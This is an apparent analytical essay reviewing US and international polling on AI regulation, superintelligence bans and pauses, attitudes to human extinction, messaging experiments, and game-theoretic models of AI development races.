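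AIPI's guardrails option was also easy to support. It would require models to have guardrails against extreme risks, including protections to prevent them from "evading human control". But the regulation advocates whose case AIPI summarises say that keeping highly capable AI under control is still an unsolved problem. If they are right, nobody can yet provide all the protections that 66% of voters chose. A respondent who expected the guardrails to fail might have preferred the ban, but the question gave no reason to expect that.

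About 34% of people polled by the Future of Life Institute said they would accept superhuman AI once it is confirmed safe, but they may disagree about what counts as confirmation. Some might accept a company's own tests, while others might want the scientific consensus that the institute mentions in its summary. If nobody can supply the required proof, the condition would in effect prohibit superhuman AI.

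The institute also asked about several approaches separately, so respondents could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development was supported by 73%, and an immediate pause until safety is proven by 64%. At least 37% must have supported both. Those answers are consistent if they want a pause first and regulated development afterwards, but the overlap means the 64% figure doesn't show that people prefer a pause to regulation. Some answers from respondents who work in AI or machine learning are harder to reconcile. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among them, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

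Support for a pause fell to 48% when Politico's poll made people choose between two options. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, one option was that AI is already advanced enough and its makers should pause to reduce the risks. The other was that work on more powerful models should continue because of the significant benefits for humanity. Neither option fitted people who think AI is dangerous but far from good enough. The polling firm gave the same choice to more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, and it exceeded support for continuing in every country.

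Polls that ask about a ban without offering an alternative policy have found majority support for years. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 63% of US adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, as Anthis and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. AIPI asked that year whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, and 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The majority support for the Sanders–Casar bill is therefore probably not just a reaction to the alarming news of summer 2026.

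A poll question about one bill alone is fair because it resembles the final vote in Congress, when members can usually choose only between that bill and existing law. But opponents can propose a milder bill long before that vote, and AIPI's results suggest that many supporters of a ban would switch to it. The Sanders–Casar bill might lose fewer supporters this way than a simple ban would, because it already includes a regulator and an end to the pause.

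### Party, sex and age

Majorities of Democrats and Republicans give the same answer to most of these questions, although the gap between them varies a great deal.

| Position | Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the Sanders–Casar bill | Common Dreams | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| A ban rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| A ban rather than guardrails | AI Policy Institute | 26% | 19% | 18% |
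| Guardrails rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 74% | 77% |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | AI Policy Institute | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| No AI smarter than humans until developers can show control | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| Shared international safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 55% | 60% | 49% |

The AI Policy Institute interviewed only about 350 people from each party, so a gap between the parties of less than roughly ten points could be due to chance. The gap is 17 points on whether people prefer a ban to no regulation. The institute nevertheless calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest as 11 points, on export controls. That description fits guardrails and off switches much better than bans.

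The parties also differ on how fast AI should develop. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times reported that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". In Politico's poll, Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, while The Blaze gives 58% to 28% for the left. A Republican politician has the support of most Republican voters for regulating AI but would face a divided party over halting it.

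Women are more cautious than men wherever these polls compare them. In AIPI's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Men made up two-thirds of the people who told the Future of Life Institute that companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

Poll results conflict on how views of AI vary with age. AIPI found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over, and only half of the younger group preferred required government review to voluntary review. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60. So did Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, which describes a December 2025 poll. CBS found that views did not closely follow age. The polls used different questions and samples. Fox drew its respondents at random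 from a national voter file, whereas AIPI used people who had signed up to take surveys, and young people who do that may be unusual. The generation gap is a poor basis for planning a campaign until better data show which way it runs.

### Competing with China

In a July 2023 AIPI poll conducted by YouGov, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The objection that slowing down would help China was already familiar that year, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that people in democracies should prefer his company's success to that of authoritarian governments. In 2024, AIPI asked more directly about racing China, and three-quarters of voters in each party preferred a careful approach over being first, according to TIME.

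When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and speed, most still choose caution. In Fox's December 2025 poll, about 8 in 10 voters wanted to develop AI carefully to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In June 2026, 69% of AIPI's respondents wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models for safety, and 19% wanted it to help American companies develop AI quickly. AP-NORC's respondents likewise gave human control of AI a much higher priority than competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not understand why Americans had to do something just because China was doing it.

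People still care about the race with China. Most of CBS's respondents thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. In AIPI's June survey, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% gave priority to developers' freedom to innovate. The question did not offer safety as an alternative, so the 71% does not show that people would choose racing over safety.

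Someone can consistently want American AI companies to slow down and still stay ahead if they believe the country can hold its rivals back. Most Americans support measures meant to do this. In the same survey, 64% supported export controls to limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, while 16% opposed them. In addition, 70% would require developers to protect their systems well enough to stop foreign governments from obtaining the technology. Whether these measures would delay rivals long enough is a separate question, which few respondents can have studied.

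If the measures fail, the United States would face a harder choice between accepting more danger and accepting a smaller lead. Politico's pollster came closest to asking about this. IRTAFAX reported that almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if that meant taking risks. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report on the same poll, says majorities in several of the six countries would accept falling behind if it meant developing AI more responsibly. Falling behind is a smaller sacrifice for Spain or Canada, which are not in the lead.

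If China agreed to slow down too, the choice would be easier, and the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek such agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. International cooperation has public support, but less than domestic rules do. When AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, 55% were in favour and 26% against. The question included the objection that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions, but the objection also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so China may not be the whole reason for the lower figure.

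Here too, the alternative offered in the question affects how divided the parties look. Support for AIPI's shared standards was only six points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. But when Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Many Republicans would evidently accept international standards but would rather the United States made its own.

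### Whom people want in charge

AIPI found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When Fox's December poll asked who should oversee AI, more voters chose the technology industry (28%) than state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%), but the question split government oversight into those three options.

The two polls' results are almost the same once you add up Fox's answers for the different branches and levels of government, which together got 61%. The industry came first only because Fox split government into three options and listed the industry as one.

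People have little confidence in AI companies. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 12% of likely voters trusted AI developers to give safety enough priority and 70% did not. Demand Progress campaigns against the industry's legislative agenda, but other pollsters have found similar distrust. Gallup (2026), which asked about businesses' use of AI in general, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

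The public distrusts the government on AI as well as companies. In May 2026, two-thirds of adults told CBS News that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Still, many people who doubt the government want it to do more. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum say it has done too little to regulate AI.

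When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents preferred scientists to politicians. International scientific organisations came first, with national regulatory agencies a close second. AI companies came fourth overall but first among respondents who knew least about what AI can do. However, no international scientific organisation has the power to stop a company from training a model.

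Most voters also want states to keep a role in regulating AI. In AIPI's survey, half would let states regulate it until Congress passes a federal law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules with no such limit. 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

### Which claims survive a change of wording

AIPI asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways to test how much wording mattered. In five questions, voters chose between oversight and a lighter approach, and in the other three they said whether they supported a single proposal. Oversight won by at least five to two on every question, with support ranging from 59% for national-security testing of AI models to 78% for mandatory standards rather than none. The questions described somewhat different policies, so the 19-point range does not measure the effect of wording alone.

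Counterarguments seem to matter more. When AIPI gave voters the case for and against a proposal, between 55% and 71% supported it. When it only asked them to agree or disagree with statements about the off switch, loss of control and smarter-than-human AI, between 82% and 86% agreed. Those ideas are also simpler and more appealing, so the missing counterarguments cannot explain the whole difference. A politician should still expect support to be nearer the lower range once a campaign against a measure begins.

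Support for mandatory rules survives opposing arguments, at least in a survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gave respondents arguments for and against five proposals for federal AI regulation. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties supported all five proposals. Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to prioritise AI safety even if that slowed development, according to Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025).

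Two surveys also found that most Americans want companies to show that superhuman AI is safe before building it. In AIPI's survey, 82% agreed with a bare statement of this position. In the Future of Life Institute's, 64% supported it, including people who would never allow superhuman AI. Slower development is similarly popular. Eight times as many people told AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast as said it is moving too slowly.

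Support for a pause depends more on how the question is asked. It can reach 64% when respondents can also approve of other policies, but in Politico's poll it was just under half when the alternative was to continue for the benefits. Even then, far more people chose to pause than to continue.

Support for a ban ranges from 21% to 68%, depending on what the ban covers and what alternatives voters are offered. The most useful comparison would be between a permanent ban on superintelligence alone and mandatory guardrails, with today's AI remaining legal under both, but none of these pollsters offered that choice. The closest result comes from the Future of Life Institute, which found that 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, even though they could have chosen to wait for proof that it was safe.

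## How firm these opinions are

Support for mandatory oversight of AI held up when the AI Policy Institute varied the wording of its questions, but rewording a question tests an opinion only mildly. Someone who tells a pollster that nobody should build superintelligence might answer differently after hearing a good counterargument or learning the downsides of a ban. Experiments can test this better than ordinary polls, by randomly assigning people to read different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the texts.

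### What people think is bad about extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but a sizable minority do not. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans called it bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found figures between 66% and 70% in three small surveys, two American and one Chinese. Most of the other respondents thought extinction would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good.

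People who agree that extinction is bad may have different reasons. Schubert and colleagues used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish two of them. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People who care mainly about the deaths should see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, because going from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%. Those who care mainly about humanity's future should see a bigger difference between the last two, because survivors of the 80% catastrophe could rebuild and have descendants. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give this second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

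Each of 1,251 British participants answered one of five versions of the question, assigned at random, and 855 Americans later did the same. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among the 78% to 92% in each group who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 |
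| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 |
| Original, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| Humanity has a utopian future unless it dies out | 77 | 67 |

Only about a fifth of participants found extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, and a short reminder about the long term doubled that share. Responses to every other version of the question differed clearly from responses to the original, except for the sterility version among American participants. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the future. The responses about zebras support this, since people presumably grieve less for individual zebras and so focus more on the species.

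However, the prompts may have done more than remind people of things they already knew. The reminder asked participants to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, which hinted at what the researchers thought important. The utopian version promised an end to war, crime and sadness, and was the only one to mention the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture. Any of these details could explain its high score. There is better evidence that reflection matters: people who did well on a test that rewards resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, although this is only a correlation.

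These unstable answers matter less for AI policy than they might seem to. A person who fears extinction because billions would die has much the same reason to oppose AI that would kill 80% of humanity. The results should mainly worry campaigners who appeal to future generations, because most people do not think about those generations until prompted.

People agree less on how much priority to give preventing extinction than on whether extinction would be bad. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63% agreed. When 251 other Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, just behind law and order and just ahead of transport. The first group's median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, but the median chance they said would make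 it the top priority was 30%. Among 143 Chinese respondents, the medians were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked one group how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The comparison made extinction look bigger, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet this group was not clearly more willing to put extinction risks ahead of healthcare, education and three other issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks), it averaged 0.64, against 0.54 for the control group, a gap that chance could explain. In a second experiment, with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size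 of its consequences. Their priorities were almost identical to those of the untrained group (−0.69 and −0.68), and they gave extinction a lower probability (a median of 5% against 12%).

Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, but their two control groups give some reason to doubt this. The groups answered on the same scale only two months apart, yet they scored 0.54 and −0.68, on opposite sides of the midpoint. Everyone in the first experiment, including the control group, had just considered a scenario in which everyone in the world dies, while the control group in the second had only answered two questions about probabilities. What people read immediately before the question may have affected their priorities more than either intervention did, although differences between the recruits could explain some of the gap.

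### Talking about extinction or about jobs

Campaigners who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to mention it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talking about jobs and children would work better, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Its four authors all work for advocacy or campaign organisations.

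A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages picked at random, and respondents chose the most and the least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came fourth out of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest theme across all demographics is slightly overstated.

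Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, even though they too could kill enormous numbers of people, so the scale of the harm is unlikely to be what puts people off. Unfamiliarity is a more likely reason, because most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, while an AI has never taken over a country.

The method ranks the 18 messages against one another, but the ranking could look the same whether all of them made people more willing to act or none did. The study had no control group, and nobody had to sign a petition or write to a politician. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain. And if a message about jobs did lead people to protest, they might well demand unemployment benefits rather than limits on superintelligence.

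Other critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in the first half of 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

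The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. "Unclear" marks differences that chance could explain after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Belief | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
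| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

The headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of existential harm. When the third experiment repeated that question on a ten-point scale, the effect was too uncertain to rule out chance. Only the estimate of −0.42 suggests a distraction, and that result did not recur in the larger third experiment.

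Both papers found that immediate harms matter more to people than existential ones, but they conflict over how people respond to hearing about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most of the public to dismiss stark messages about it, whereas the headlines Hoes and Gilardi showed participants moved their beliefs slightly toward what the headlines said. But Trippenbach's team asked which message was most compelling, while Hoes and Gilardi asked what people believed after reading one. A headline about extinction can shift beliefs a little and still be less compelling than a message about jobs. Neither result shows that anybody became politically active. Hoes and Gilardi's earlier experiments recorded whether participants would sign a petition, which bears directly on the dispute, but the main text of their article does not give the result.

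Both teams also finished before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The research firm Engagious describes two rounds of focus groups in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Participants in the first round tended to regard catastrophic risks as conjecture. For the second, Engagious removed references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei from its script and described the break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and removing the executives' names may also have contributed to the change. Still, the result fits the idea that people discount AI catastrophes because they have no example in mind, and that an incident can give them one.

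Opinions would be much weaker if people were persuaded by a false example. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and tested a political advertisement on respondents. According to *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, the script said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible empirical basis. Voters persuaded by such a claim could easily change their minds once an opponent refuted it.

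### Costs and rivals

People who keep an opinion after hearing arguments against it may still drop it when it means giving up something else they value. Researchers usually study this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature adds to a package's appeal. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The packages regulated AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each gave priority to safety or to innovation, put governments or technology companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally.

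People chose packages that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than packages that put innovation first, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but these two features mattered only about a quarter as much. The 12-point gap looks small beside the 80% of Americans who told Gallup that safety should come first even if it slows development. Part of the difference may arise because safety cannot affect the choice when both packages in a pair put it first, which pulls the average towards 50%.

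The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China. In China it was small enough to be due to chance, although support there for regulating AI in general was among the highest of the seven countries. International rules were popular in five of the countries, but Americans showed no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. That is discouraging for a treaty, which both governments would have to sign. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did, and politicians probably meet more people like them.

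However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents what safety would cost or what rival countries were doing, and none of the packages included a pause. Respondents might also give up "innovation" more readily than a pay rise or a new cancer drug because the term is vague.

An older American experiment did include costs. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from before ChatGPT, asked people how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made an arms race worse. The second was that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so a person's answer to one statement was almost no help in predicting their answer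 to the other.

Some of GovAI's respondents read one of three short articles before answering. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war, and the third gave the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all. Only the Musk article had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but it did little to raise support for cooperation. The drawbacks mentioned in each statement did not vary between respondents, so the experiment cannot show how much they reduced support.

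The same problem affects a survey in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). In April 2026, most voters surveyed chose stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. To measure how much that risk reduced support, the firm would have had to ask a second random group about the same rules without mentioning the risk.

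Many Americans have not yet decided whom they would trust with advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. In it, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who picked an institution, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one. People who feared Chinese dominance were more likely than others to trust the US government or private companies, but not noticeably less likely to trust a multinational partnership. For many of them, fear of China seems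 compatible with international control.

The main thing missing from this research is an experiment that tests support for a pause or a treaty at different economic costs. A limited search for randomised studies that state such a cost found none, though some may exist. The experiment would present policy packages that differ in their yearly cost to a household, the length of the pause and whether China takes part. If support fell by 5 percentage points for every extra $100 a year and rose by 15 points if China joined (both numbers are invented), China's participation would offset a cost of $300 a year per household. Without such an estimate, nobody can say whether most voters would still support a pause if they blamed it for a recession.

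### Time to think

Surveys usually give people a few minutes to consider a question that experts have argued about for decades. A deliberative poll asks a random sample of the public the same questions before and after they read balanced briefing material, question experts who disagree, and discuss the issue in small groups. A citizens' assembly usually takes longer and ends with its members making recommendations. The University of Maryland's survey on federal regulation gave respondents only the arguments for and against, and they did not have to defend their opinions to anybody.

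The effects of arguments about AI risk can be hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" poll of Americans, which the group ran four times because the first results were confusing.

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University had more time to think, but heard mainly one side. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions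 before and after the event.

Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine chose a higher probability range after the event, six chose a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer. Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

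People who go to an evening lecture with that title are not typical of the public, or even of Harvard. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement about global priorities. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question about probability.

The Harvard survey also had no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but this doesn't show that the arguments caused the shift. After an hour with a speaker, some people may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Another 40 people took only the first survey, and they may have been the least impressed. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

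People who knew less about the subject before the event were much more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who said they had heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among people with moderate knowledge, 39% raised theirs, as did 22% of those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten is too few to draw any conclusion about experts, and people rated their prior knowledge only after the event. But those who had heard a little also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after hearing a single speaker. Voters who are equally new to the subject may be just as easy to persuade, and an equally good speaker on the other side might reverse the change.

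## Why prevention can fail although most people want it

An AI catastrophe could happen even if most people firmly wanted to prevent it. Some explanations focus on the difficulty of organising a large public, others on competition between developers or states, and one on disagreement about how much risk is worth taking. The remedies differ, so it matters which explanation fits AI. The models below are heavily simplified and most of their numbers are invented, so they can help show what follows from an assumption but can't forecast anything.

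### Organised companies and an unorganised public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign wins a law that protects everyone, people who did nothing benefit as much as those who gave time or money. Each person therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the effort to others. Small groups have less trouble with this because each member gets a larger share of the benefit, may find it worthwhile to provide it alone, and can easily see who isn't contributing.

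Suppose that a law to limit dangerous AI is worth $100 to each of 200 million adults and would cost each of five companies $1 billion. In total, the public would gain $20 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. Suppose also that every $10 million either side spends on campaigning shifts the law's chance of passing by five percentage points. A company that spends $10 million saves $50 million on average, so it spends the money. An adult who gives $100 shifts the chance by one in two million and gets back, on average, a small fraction of a cent. Yet the public as a whole would gain $1 billion for every $10 million its members gave.

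A law that might save your life is worth far more than $100 to you, but you would still gain little by donating to support it. Even if each adult would pay $100,000 for the protection, a $100 donation would return only five cents' worth of benefit to the donor.

Olson's argument does not easily explain why people give to large causes, from the abolition of slavery to the protection of whales. He replied that organisations attract members with private rewards, such as insurance or a magazine, but concern for others is a simpler explanation. In the example, the donation that returns five cents to its donor is worth $10 million to the 200 million adults together. A donor who valued a stranger's protection at one hundred-thousandth of their own would break even. Voting also takes much less effort than campaigning, so a majority can win without organising if enough of its members vote on the issue,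 but few Americans yet vote on AI.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether they burden a few people or many, and whether they benefit a few or many.

| | Few benefit | Many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Few pay | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: only the opponents are organised |
| Many pay | Client politics: the beneficiaries quietly get their way | Majoritarian politics: neither side has a special reason to organise |

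A pause falls under entrepreneurial politics. A few developers, their investors and their suppliers would bear most of the immediate cost of protecting everyone. Wilson thought such policies could pass if a skilled campaigner, whom he called an entrepreneur, roused the public and put the opponents on the defensive. A scandal or a disaster often helps. Senator Sanders is trying to be such a campaigner, and the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of incident that could help him.

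Mandatory outside audits have the same broad structure, but they cost developers much less, so developers have less reason to fight them. They also benefit a small group, the auditing firms, which moves the issue towards interest-group politics. Large developers might welcome audits that smaller rivals could not afford. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

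A limit on data centres in one town is mostly interest-group politics. The neighbours would avoid the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, while the builder, the landowner and construction workers would lose. Neighbours can meet in person and see who takes part, so a local limit should be easier to win than a pause. But it does the least to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer can build in the next county. A national limit would do more, but its benefits would be spread across as many people as those of a pause.

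In practice, a policy's place in the table depends on which effects people notice. If a pause delayed a cancer drug or reduced the value of pension funds, it would harm many voters as well, and its place would shift towards majoritarian politics. This becomes more likely as more households and businesses rely on AI.

### Trading safety for speed

Olson and Wilson can explain why a few companies defeat a worried majority, but not why people who fear a catastrophe would help to cause one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an explanation, using a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability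 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters more than recklessness.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, or never start if full safety is already the better choice:

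s = min(1, μ/(ne))

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the fraction for two teams is 1.25, so both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. A promise to share the winner's profits should also help, because losing would hurt less.

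Their most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster their formulas imply when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader knows the size of its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The runner-up's payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it accepts defeat. It accepts defeat only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.1 and runs a 90% chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about its rivals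 is less tempted to cut safety, because it cannot tell whether a small cut would decide the race. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when that capability is low.

The weakest part of the model is that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that such a static race leaves out whether firms can observe each other and coordinate over time. The model also doesn't let teams drop out. Some safety work makes an AI more reliable and easier to sell, so it may slow a company down less than the term c − s implies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A company that expected to be sued for its own accidents, while its rivals were not, would have more reason to be careful.

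### Temptation or mistrust

In a simpler kind of model, two states each choose whether to hold back from building superintelligence or race to build it. The table shows the outcomes for one state, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A state that gets 4 is free-riding, because it benefits from its rival's caution without being cautious itself. A promise alone would not make either state hold back, since each would break it even if it trusted the other to keep its own.

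Now suppose that superintelligence is so dangerous to its own makers that racing alone is worth only 2. A state should then hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because 3 beats 2, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when p is above one half.

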